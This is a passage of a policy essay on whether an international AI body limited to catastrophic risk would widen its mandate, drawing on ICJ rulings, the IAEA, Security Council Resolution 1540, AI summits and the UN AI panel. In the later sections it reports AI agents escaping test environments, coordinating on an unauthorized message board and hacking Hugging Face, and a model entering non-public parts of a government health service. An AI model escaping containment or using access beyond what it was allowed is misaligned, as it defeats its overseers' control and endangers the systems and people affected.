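Such practice has to show that the parties agree, not just that most of them voted for something. In the WHO case, the judges found that earlier resolutions dealt with the effects of nuclear weapons but not their legality. They also held that the 1993 request, which the assembly adopted over opposition, could not create an agreed practice by itself. The Australian judge Percy Spender had warned in 1962 that a majority in a UN body should not be able to rewrite the Charter by repeatedly exceeding the body's powers. The dispute over the IAEA's authority to look for undeclared material raised the same problem, because the agency relied partly on decisions by a board on which most members had no seat.

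Jan Klabbers, a Dutch scholar of international organizations, doubts that these doctrines can settle much. Speciality and implied powers both start from an organization's function, but its members and staff may describe that function differently. One government may think an AI body exists to test dangerous models, while its director thinks it exists to keep humanity safe. Each description supports a different set of powers, and the law has no neutral way to choose between them. The WHO case suggests that Klabbers is slightly too skeptical, because the judges did reject one description of the organization's role. But few requests will be as far from a body's ordinary work as that one.

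In *To Reform the World* (2017), the legal scholar Guy Fiti Sinclair describes how the ILO, UN peacekeeping and the World Bank grew without formal amendments, often helped by legal arguments from their own officials. The World Bank's founding treaty forbids it to interfere in politics and allows it to consider only economic matters. In 1990 its general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, advised that the Bank could work on aspects of governance that affected a country's economy, such as its civil service and legal system. He also named political matters that the Bank should leave alone. The prohibition stayed in the treaty while the Bank took up subjects that its founders would probably have considered political.

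### Who can take the dispute to court?

The UN General Assembly, the Security Council, and other UN bodies and agencies that the Assembly has authorized can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but a single state cannot. A majority that expects to lose has little reason to ask. In the bakery case, the employers' delegates needed the ILO's governing body to forward their request. It did so by 17 votes to none, although most of its members thought the ILO was in the right. It also declared that this would not set a precedent.

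The judges in the WHO case examined the organization's powers only because the WHO had asked them for an advisory opinion, and they had to check whether it was entitled to ask. If the WHO's assembly had instead passed a resolution declaring nuclear weapons illegal, no court would have reviewed it automatically.

Some treaties, including the WHO's constitution (Article 75), let a member take a dispute about their meaning to the International Court of Justice. But only states can be parties to such a case, so the objecting government would have to sue another member instead of the organization. National courts offer little help because international organizations usually have immunity from lawsuits.

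The European Union is an exception, since its member states can ask the EU's own court to cancel an EU law. Germany did this after other governments outvoted it on a broad ban on tobacco advertising. In 2000 the court struck down the ban because it went beyond the EU's power to regulate the common market. Few worldwide bodies have a court with this authority.

Without a court to review its powers, an organization usually judges them itself. The International Court of Justice repeated in 1996 that each organ must determine its own jurisdiction "in the first place at least". In many disputes, no court ever hears the case, so the organ's own decision stands.

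An advisory opinion may also change little. After the 1962 ruling in the UN's favour, France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay. The quarrel disrupted the General Assembly's 1964 session, and in 1965 the United States gave up trying to have the Assembly suspend the defaulters' votes. By contrast, after the judges found in 1960 that the UN's shipping agency had chosen its safety committee in breach of its own constitution, the agency's members dissolved the committee and elected another.

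### Deepfakes, pathogens and persuasion

Suppose a treaty creates an AI body outside the UN system and lets it make binding rules "to prevent the use of AI to cause mass casualties". Over several years, its members ask it to regulate election deepfakes, a model that helps design pathogens, and the persuasive power of AI models in general.

Election deepfakes are fake recordings of candidates or officials, made with AI. A government might argue that a convincing fake could start riots that kill many people. This resembles the WHO's argument about primary prevention, and it should fail for a similar reason. Most election deepfakes mislead voters without killing anyone, so a general rule against them would mainly protect elections, a task the treaty does not mention. The body could still make a rule against fake evacuation orders designed to send crowds into danger, because its purpose would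 be to save lives, even if someone planned to use such a fake on election day.

The body could clearly require the developer of the pathogen model to test whether the model helps people make a virus more dangerous, and to block that help. The rule might slow some vaccine research, but this would be incidental, like the effect on manufacturers when governments regulated white lead. It is less clear whether the body could also make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers' orders, since these companies may not use AI at all. If the rule for models could not work without such checks, the body could cite the bakery case, in which a rule meant to protect employees also applied to the owners.

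Persuasive power is much harder to classify. A highly persuasive model might talk a laboratory technician into handing over a deadly virus or help a terrorist group recruit, but it might also sell insurance or win votes. Researchers could measure general persuasiveness by having people discuss a subject with the model and checking how far their opinions move. This test would not distinguish the ability to recruit terrorists from the ability to win an argument about taxes.

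If the body proposed a limit on this general ability, the tests from the court cases would give different answers:

| Test | What it would ask | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Essential to its duties (1949) | Can the body prevent mass-casualty misuse without the limit? | Probably fails, because the body could block dangerous help directly |
| Appropriate to its purpose (1962) | Would the limit help to prevent such misuse? | Probably passes |
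| Sufficient connection (1996) | Is the limit linked closely enough to the body's functions? | Unclear, because the judges did not say how close the link must be |
| Incidental regulation (1922 and 1926) | Are the effects on ordinary persuasion only a by-product? | Doubtful, because ordinary uses would far outnumber dangerous ones |
| Later practice | Have the members agreed on this reading of the treaty? | No answer when the body is new |

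The judges' argument about the UN system would not help either, because no international agency is in charge of persuasion. A cautious body could avoid the problem by testing only whether a model can talk people into specific acts, such as releasing a pathogen, and that rule would probably pass every legal test that applies to a new body. But the law would not force the body to choose this rule over the broader one unless someone could bring the case to court.

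The answer could also change over time. Suppose the body starts publishing a non-binding yearly report on how persuasive leading models are, and all the members welcome it. Ten years later, the staff could cite those reports as evidence that the members had always understood persuasion to be part of the mandate. A government that disagreed would do well to object in writing to the first report, because lawyers could later treat its silence as consent.

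## Can a state refuse an expansion it does not want?

A written objection protects a state's legal position, but the work can continue. To stay out of an expansion, a state needs a rule that lets it refuse, and it must be able to bear the consequences.

### Five ways a change can bind a state

| How the change takes effect | Where the regimes use it | What a refuser faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate protocol or treaty that each state joins | The IAEA's Additional Protocol, the ITU's Dubai treaty, the WHO's Pandemic Agreement | The old rules still apply to it, but other states may make joining a condition of trade |
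| An opt-out rule | The International Health Regulations | It must reject the change before the deadline |
| A majority amendment that binds all members | The IAEA's Statute, the WHO's constitution | It must comply or leave |
| Consensus | The export-control lists | It can block the change, but the others can act without it |
| Practice that nobody votes on | The IAEA's inspection plans for individual countries, some of the ITU's work on AI | It has nothing to reject, so it can only protest, withhold cooperation or cut funds |

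Majority amendment has done little to expand the IAEA, because two-thirds of the governments agree on few subjects, even though it looks the most dangerous to sovereignty.

An opt-out rule favours governments with enough lawyers to read every amendment. A state whose small health ministry misses a ten-month deadline for opting out is bound as firmly as one that agreed. A consensus rule formally protects small and large states equally, but Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement did not stop Western governments from adding items to their national export control lists.

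The ITU also directs its staff through majority resolutions. These put no duties on outvoted members, but those members' contributions help pay for the work.

### Nuclear suppliers and the Additional Protocol

A state may legally decline the Additional Protocol, but the countries that sell nuclear technology can still refuse to sell to it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, which appear in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), normally require a buyer without nuclear weapons to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement before it can import ordinary nuclear goods, such as reactors and fuel. The conditions are stricter for enrichment and reprocessing technology, either of which can be used to make material for a bomb. Enrichment concentrates the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium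 from used fuel.

*New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs 2011) describes how the members negotiated the stricter conditions. After the discovery in 2003 that smugglers had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with enrichment technology, the United States proposed banning its sale to any country that did not already have it. Nearly all the other members objected, and by 2008 Washington had given up the idea. The group then drafted criteria that buyers would have to meet, including the Additional Protocol.

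Brazil and Argentina had not signed a protocol and did not intend to. Officials in Brazil's defence ministry opposed it for military reasons, and Argentina held back out of regard for Brazil. Since both countries belonged to the group, they could block the new rules. The 2008 draft therefore offered an alternative that suited them, a regional inspection arrangement approved by the IAEA. Only two such arrangements existed, the European Union's and ABACC, through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other.

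Some governments and IAEA officials disliked this exemption because ABACC did not give the agency the tools to look for undeclared work. They also feared that excusing two important countries would make it harder to persuade others to accept the protocol. South Africa objected to the requirement itself, arguing that the protocol was voluntary, so suppliers should not make it compulsory for buyers. It was the last member to agree, in June 2011.

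The final text says suppliers should sell this technology only to a country that has a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. "Pending this", a country may qualify by applying suitable safeguards, which may include a regional arrangement. "Pending" implies the protocol will come eventually, but the text sets no date. Brazil read this to mean it did not need a protocol, and officials from many supplier countries agreed.

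Brazil's victory was mostly one of principle. Hibbs thought any supplier was unlikely to sell either country the technology, because members had transferred it very rarely since 1978. The guidelines also let each supplier add its own conditions. Refusing did Brazil little harm, since it already had an enrichment programme. The harm would have been much greater if the condition had covered every nuclear export, and at the same 2011 meeting Brazil agreed to continue talks toward extending it that far.

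The guidelines also require a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology to commit to the IAEA's safety standards. A group of supplier states thus imposed on some buyers standards that the IAEA's own board had refused to make binding. No IAEA official exceeded a mandate, and a government could not have learned of the obligation by reading the IAEA's Statute.

Guzman (2012), in *Doctor Frankenstein's International Organizations*, points out that when governments founded the World Trade Organization (WTO), they absorbed the older trade agreement into it, so no country could keep the old arrangement and decline the new one. Developing countries that opposed stricter protection for patents and copyright had to accept it or lose their place in the trading system. Guzman also offers a kinder interpretation, that the package let poorer countries gain something on trade in return. Both may be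 true, and in either case the developing countries' signatures are weak evidence of whether they wanted the patent rules.

### A law from the Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind a state that has signed nothing except the UN Charter. It did so on 28 April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every country to make it illegal for "non-State actors", mainly terrorists and smugglers, to possess or traffic nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Countries must also guard the materials for such weapons and control their export. The full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004).

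The Council had usually used its binding powers against a particular country or conflict. This resolution, like one on terrorism in 2001, required all governments to pass certain laws, with no end date. The five permanent members had negotiated the draft for months before showing it to most other countries. Several governments demanded a public debate, which took place six days before the vote.

In the UN Security Council's transcript of that debate, Pakistan objected to duties that states' "sovereign legislatures have not freely accepted". It doubted that a council whose permanent members had both nuclear weapons and vetoes was the right body to supervise everyone else. India complained that the Council was legislating more and more, and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" It said it would accept no duties from treaties it had not signed. Peru wanted countries to be able to settle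 the rules as equals, through a treaty.

South Africa made the more practical complaint that the draft told governments to control "related materials" without listing them. Many such materials have ordinary uses, so the controls might affect hospitals, universities and even veterinary clinics. The obvious solution was to borrow the export-control groups' lists, but Pakistan opposed this because countries outside those groups had no say in the lists.

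The sponsors mainly answered that a resolution would be faster than a treaty. Existing treaties dealt chiefly with states, and Britain argued that only the Council could close the gap quickly and with enough authority. Singapore, a small country worried about an attack, agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said negotiations could take years. The United States promised that the resolution would not force any country to join a treaty. New Zealand supported the aim but called the draft a stopgap. It also liked that the rules would reach countries that had deliberately stayed out of the main weapons treaties, an effect close to what India feared.

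The critics won some changes as the sponsors revised the draft three times. The final version leaves each state to choose "appropriate effective" laws under its own procedures. It cannot be interpreted as changing the existing treaties or the IAEA's responsibilities. It authorizes no force or sanctions, so punishing a country would take a new decision. The vote was unanimous, but Pakistan still said that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" and ruled out any inspection of its nuclear sites, according to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting.

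Pakistan's claim was hard to reconcile with its vote because the Council had just legislated for the world, as the critics said. Their fear of coercion had less support in the resolution's text. Opposition later faded, and according to Nayan (2014), in *UNSCR 1540*, the non-aligned countries, a large group of mostly developing states, came to support the resolution.

They had also worried about how long the arrangement would last. The resolution created a follow-up committee for "no longer than two years", but the Council has kept renewing it, most recently for ten years, to November 2032, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022). The nuclear suppliers now also require buyers of enrichment technology to have reported their export controls to the Council, so a country that ignores the resolution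 can lose trade even if the Council never punishes it.

The Council could pass a similar resolution on AI, for example one requiring every country to stop terrorists from using advanced models to design pathogens. The United States sponsored Resolution 1540, but it now warns against letting the Council's work on AI drift toward global governance. Both positions make sense for a country that can write such laws for others and veto any it does not want to be bound by.

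### What does leaving cost?

A state that cannot refuse a change can usually leave, but Guzman lists several reasons why it may hesitate. It would lose its vote and the benefits of membership, which in the WTO's case include protected access to foreign markets. Other governments may also think it a less reliable partner. The organization may still influence it after it leaves, because rules for members can affect outsiders. If South Africa had left the UN under apartheid, it would still have faced sanctions.

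Partial exits have similar limits. In 2005, after losing a case over Mexican citizens convicted in American courts, the United States withdrew from an arrangement that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes about consular rights. The withdrawal spared it future cases of this kind, but the earlier judgment still stood.

In a 2019 article, the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organizations since 1945, or roughly three a year. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of the other members, and when others had already left. Nationalism was not the main cause. In a later book, they argue that governments often use exit, or the threat of it, to bargain for changes, and that leaving harms a state's reputation and its cooperation elsewhere.

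Their results fit the idea that growth can lead members to leave, since an organization that takes up new subjects is likely to move away from some members' preferences. But a government's preferences can also change while the organization stays the same.

### The American list of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies. The presidential memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 35 bodies outside the UN system and 31 within it. The official ground is that remaining in them is "contrary to the interests of the United States". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) expands this to "U.S. national interests, security, economic prosperity, or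 sovereignty".

Secretary of State Marco Rubio came closer to describing mission creep when he complained about sprawling global governance. According to the student news site Manual RedEye, he added that the system was "often dominated by progressive ideology and detached from national interests".

The list supports his explanation only in part. It includes bodies on climate, gender and migration, where the administration disagrees with the purpose itself. The UN's climate treaty, for example, was about climate from the beginning. The list also includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and a forum of European highway laboratories. These are among the narrowest international bodies, so a narrow mandate evidently did not guarantee that Washington would stay. Also on the list is the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that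 promotes free expression on the internet, the freedom that American officials say international bodies threaten.

The number 66 also overstates how many organizations the country has left. Some entries, such as the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, are offices that no state joins separately. For UN entities, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". The United States remains in the UN and has a vote on its budget. The list omits the IAEA, the ITU and the export-control regimes. It also omits the WHO, because the president had ordered that withdrawal a year earlier. The review of other bodies continues, according to the memorandum.

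### Does exit stop an organization from growing?

Guzman argues that the threat of a state leaving restrains an organization, because its officials usually want more members and may fail at their work if too many leave. The threat is strongest while the state is still a member. Once it has left, officials have less reason to please it unless they hope to win it back.

An opponent's exit can even make expansion easier. If a body with ten members needs a two-thirds majority to widen its mandate, a proposal with six supporters and four opponents fails, because it needs seven votes. If one opponent leaves in protest, the body has nine members and needs only six votes, so the proposal passes.

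Money can outweigh this effect. When a large contributor leaves, the secretariat may have to drop work even if the remaining members want it. But governments can cut funds without leaving, as donors did to the WHO's AIDS programme. The drop in climate work that Liu found at American-led development organizations also came while the United States was still a member. Leaving is therefore a poor way to restrain an organization, with the main exception being when the organization cannot replace the member's money, data or technology. It may still be a good way for a state to avoid duties it dislikes.

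### Guzman's monster

Guzman argues that an organization can be useful only if it can sometimes act when a member disagrees, and that this ability also lets it harm the member. He calls this the Frankenstein problem, comparing states to Victor Frankenstein, who could not control the creature he built. Unlike Frankenstein, governments see the danger in advance and take precautions, such as vetoes, non-binding powers and narrow mandates.

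His theory predicts that bodies with the strongest powers will have the narrowest subjects. The organization that inspects chemical plants for weapons fits this pattern, and so does the UN General Assembly, which may discuss nearly anything but can't bind anyone. The European Union and the Security Council are exceptions. A catastrophe-only AI body with power to inspect would fit the pattern well.

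Guzman thinks governments have taken these precautions too far. A veto for every member can remove most of the benefit of having an organization. He accepts that states with less control would regret more decisions, but believes better cooperation on the world's largest problems would outweigh those regrets. He does not try to prove this.

Guzman's best example also supports the other side. South Africa helped to found the UN in 1945 and had good reason to think its racial policies were safe from the Security Council, because the Charter limited the Council's binding powers to threats to peace and otherwise barred the UN from interfering in domestic matters. The United States also had segregation at the time. By 1977 politics had changed, and the Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa. Guzman is glad of the result, as most people are. But a government deciding whether to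 join an AI body can't know whether it will approve of what others use the treaty for in thirty years.

It is also hard to add up the gains as Guzman does. A body could benefit the world overall but leave one member worse off, and that member has no duty to join for the sake of the overall gain. Paying it to accept the loss might help, but would require a larger bargain and probably a wider mandate.

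Another difficulty is that Guzman judges how much power states give away mainly from founding treaties. Governments may be too cautious when they write those treaties and too careless later, when staff take up new work that few ministers notice. If so, governments could safely give an AI body stronger powers over a few dangers, as Guzman would like, only if they watched its budget and staffing much more closely than usual.

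### Who can afford to refuse?

Great powers can usually refuse. The United States and China each have a veto in the Security Council, and both are large enough that other countries want them in an agreement. A great power can also get exceptions for its friends. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from most of its trade restrictions at the request of the United States, France and Russia. If an AI body expanded in a way the United States disliked, the United States could stay out and tolerate the consequences. It would find it harder to stop other countries from going ahead, and American companies might still have to follow the body's rules to sell abroad.

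A weaker state's freedom to refuse depends on what it needs to buy and from whom. Brazil and Argentina could resist the protocol because they belonged to the suppliers' group, had their own inspection arrangement and did not depend on foreign enrichment technology. Most countries have none of these advantages in AI. If the few countries that supply advanced chips made signing a new inspection protocol a condition of sale, a government that imports all its chips might have to sign even though it had the legal right to refuse. Weaker states do better when they refuse together, which they can do wherever a change needs a large majority. A weaker state acting alone has more to fear from a supplier's terms than from an AI body's staff, and the supplier could impose those terms even if no such body existed.

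## Have existing AI institutions kept to their first scope?

In 2023 governments began to hold AI safety summits and set up institutes to test AI, concerned mainly with extreme risks. The summits soon took up much broader subjects, while the British and American institutes dropped some of the subjects they had covered. In nearly every case a government or a vote of governments made the change, not a secretariat.

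### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain invited governments to Bletchley Park to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from these models. This was the closest the AI summits have come to a catastrophe-only agenda, but the declaration also mentions disinformation, bias, privacy and the needs of developing countries.

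| Summit | Who endorsed the declaration | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Frontier risks, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and loss of control |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States and Britain | Access, market concentration, jobs and the environment, with safety as one item among several |
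| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organizations, including the United States, Britain and China | Access to computing and data, economic growth, skills, science, efficiency, and secure and trusted AI |

The summits have no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Each host sends the invitations, picks the themes and leads the drafting. South Korea added innovation and inclusion but kept much of the original subject, and 16 companies promised there to define the level of risk at which they would not release a model. France replaced "Safety" in the title with "Action", and President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and put development first. Switzerland is due to host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

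Governments could refuse a text they disliked, as Britain and the United States did in Paris. Britain said the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The United States rejected the text even though it shared France's wish to move the discussion away from safety. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later.

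A likely cause of this widening is that most countries have no frontier developers and would get little from a meeting about frontier models alone. The IAEA's poorer members wanted technical aid alongside inspections for similar reasons. Staff ambition cannot explain the change, because there were no staff. The wider agenda also disappointed people who cared about the first one. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity, saying it gave too little time to the dangers of advanced systems.

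France had another chance to set an agenda when it hosted the G7 in June 2026. The leaders called for a safer digital space for minors, with chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own scheme for developers of advanced AI to report how they manage risk.

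### What the British and American institutes dropped

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and loss of control, as well as effects on society. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute kept its work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons.

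Along with its new name, the institute got a new team, which Kyle set up with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse. These crimes are grave but are not catastrophes of the kind discussed at Bletchley. The institute therefore gave up one set of social questions and took on another that the government thought more urgent.

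The American institute began in the same month as the British one, inside the standards agency NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. He also told it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a trade policy task that has little to do with testing.

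CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that September also went beyond security. CAISI measured how easily users could misuse the models, but it also counted how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's account of disputed subjects. Some of this is useful to buyers who want to know what a model tends to say. But it is a judgment about political content, and the minister responsible for CAISI had just complained that national security was being used to justify censorship.

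In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But its place in the government is less secure. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up the voluntary scheme for early access to new models and put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, giving NIST only a consulting role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether CAISI's tests would be part of that scheme or run alongside it.

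Neither institute had a founding law, so one minister could change its scope with an announcement. An international body would be harder to redirect, which would protect its members from one government's changing priorities. A government also could not cut back the body's work as fast as Kyle and Lutnick cut back the work of the institutes.

### A UN panel with written limits

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must produce a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, so they may present evidence but not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss that evidence. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military matters.

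The Assembly gave the Dialogue a mandate that covers almost every civilian aspect of AI. The themes listed on the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page include the "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications" of AI, as well as open-source software and help for developing countries with computing. Work on economics would therefore not be mission creep, since it was in the mandate that all members accepted by consensus. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay nevertheless cast the only votes against appointing the panel's members, with 117 countries in favour, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

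The panel's first report, presented in July 2026, covered seven areas, including economic effects, human rights and democracy, child safety, and the security of AI systems. It estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence.

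They kept to the rule against prescribing policy, though it is easier to avoid recommending a policy outright than to avoid favoring one. The panel also argued that by the time the evidence on a danger is clear, it may be too late to act, and a government can hardly read that as neutral between acting now and waiting. Climate scientists who advise the UN work under a similar rule and face the same difficulty. It is hard to see how experts could report a serious risk without making some policies look better than others.

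### The Dialogue in Geneva

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put building countries' abilities first. Most other groups, such as researchers and campaigners, put safety first. This suggests that most governments would not put extreme risk first when setting an agenda together.

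The delegates' speeches support the same conclusion. The EJIL: Talk! analysis found that delegates repeatedly raised access to the technology but said very little about where countries might agree to stop AI from threatening peace or security. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay appealed to human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the main group of developing countries did not mention human rights in their statements. Given this division, the meeting would struggle to agree on rules for speech even if it had the power to make them.

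The clearest step outside the written limits was Secretary-General António Guterres's speech opening the session. He renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which are a military matter, and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. The speech bound nobody, and he has pressed for rules on such weapons in other forums for years, but it shows that a scope clause does little to restrain what speakers say.

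The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September in which child protection was a recurring theme. The co-chairs of the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, are expected to work toward "common understandings" on priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). That would require more of governments than exchanging views, but the New York session is the last one the General Assembly has authorized. The Dialogue will need a new decision by its members to continue, whereas the panel's term runs for three years.

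### The brief on AI agents and the Security Council

After the July report, the panel planned shorter papers on the environment, child safety and how well different governance tools work. The paper that drew attention in September was instead a brief on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It described how a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments in July. The agents coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, as the Center on International Cooperation recounts.

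This was well within the panel's civilian mandate, and it moved the panel toward the dangers that a catastrophe-only body would handle. Events can narrow an agenda as well as widen it. Much of the UN's discussion over the previous year had been about access and development, but an actual loss of control returned governments' attention to the original subject of the Bletchley summit.

The Security Council took up frontier risk the same week. Its rules made this easier, because the presidency rotates monthly and the member holding it has wide freedom to choose subjects for special meetings. Britain used its presidency to hold the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. The United States held one in December 2024, and South Korea held another in September 2025. The American delegate objected to France's meeting of 23 September 2026, though the United States had used its own presidency in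 the same way.

Members had been careful about what such meetings implied. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a statement promising to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's work, meaning that they would keep the subject under review. They took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center, an American research group, attributes their caution to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance, but thinks the statement could lead to future work.

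France's meeting was a briefing, at which members hear from speakers and state their views, and it changed nobody's legal duties. It was a small step from the earlier meetings, though the subject had narrowed from AI in general to the loss of human control. Unlike the summits and the Dialogue, the Council already has the power to change legal duties, so a government worried about scope has more reason to watch its meetings than theirs.

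### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The narrowest AI arrangement is between the two leading powers. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on government talks about AI when Trump visited China in May 2026, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At their Washington summit in September, they agreed on a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

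The channel is meant to let either government warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. Suppose an AI agent at a Chinese company escaped a test and got into the computers of an American power company. A quick warning from Beijing could keep Washington from treating the break-in as an attack by the Chinese state. Nothing announced so far gives either side the right to inspect a laboratory, demand information or stop a training run.

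*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments published nearly identical sentences about the channel, except that the White House wrote "SI incidents", for super intelligence, and the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents". The White House now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the channel is not limited to extremely advanced systems. Any limit must come from the word "incident", which neither side has defined. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had proposed before the summit that alerts cover only incidents that threaten national security.

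An Australian case shows why the definition matters. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of a government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, an American official would have had to decide whether a break-in that apparently harmed nobody was serious enough for a call. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning.

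The dialogue has a looser scope than the channel, because "benefits" could include almost any use of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over important decisions, but China's summary listed neither. On 20 November, after another Trump–Xi meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on something similar for nuclear weapons in 2024.

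Within two months, the two governments had moved from addressing incidents to addressing the conduct of war. This was hardly mission creep, since the two presidents made each decision themselves and either could have refused. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal by an American research group, draws on earlier talks to argue that Washington and Beijing can keep such contacts going when the scope stays narrow. Yet it also proposes that they share definitions, information about their domestic rules and reviews of past incidents. Some of that is necessary, because a warning is of little use to an official who does not know what the other side means by it.

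### How much can voluntary bodies prove?

None of these institutions can order a government to do anything, so they are limited evidence of how far a catastrophe-only body would expand. Governments freely add subjects to a declaration when doing so commits them to nothing. They might have opposed the same additions to a binding treaty, as they opposed binding safety standards at the IAEA. The summits may therefore overstate how far such a body would expand. But they may also understate it, because a permanent inspectorate, unlike the summits, would have staff looking for work and a budget to defend.

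The AI summits are better evidence about what governments want. The 28 countries at Bletchley, including Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, were willing to focus on frontier risk when Britain chose the subject. By the Paris and New Delhi summits, with other hosts and many more countries, the agenda had moved toward access and growth. A worldwide catastrophe-only body would face the same demand from most of its members. The written limits on the UN panel have mostly held. This is mildly encouraging, but they have been in use for only a year, and nobody has had much to gain by breaking them.

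The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai may provide a harder test. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, a year after China first proposed it. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, so it starts with a broad purpose, and the findings of Hooghe and colleagues suggest that bodies with broad purposes keep adding subjects.

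## How could a catastrophe-only AI body come to regulate content?

In September 2026, twenty governments called for an international AI body "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross certain capability thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Canada has since pressed for a global AI safety board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 3 December that AI safety and cybersecurity made the matter urgent (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Neither the governments' appeal nor Solomon's reason concerns speech.

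The content regulation that worries American officials is a body deciding which claims, opinions or images an AI model may produce, based on their effect on the people who see them. Suppose a treaty covers only loss of control and mass-casualty misuse, and creates a body that works roughly like the IAEA. An assembly of all members adopts binding standards by a two-thirds vote. A board of 35 members approves budgets and technical tests by simple majority, and the staff write the drafts. An amendment to the treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

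### Manipulation as a catastrophic risk

A body that counts mass manipulation as a catastrophe can treat persuasive output as part of its job. The European Union already lists manipulation alongside catastrophic risks. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission (2025) published a code of practice in July 2025 that gives them a way to comply. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation". The code describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. According to the code, the abilities involved could undermine democratic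 processes.

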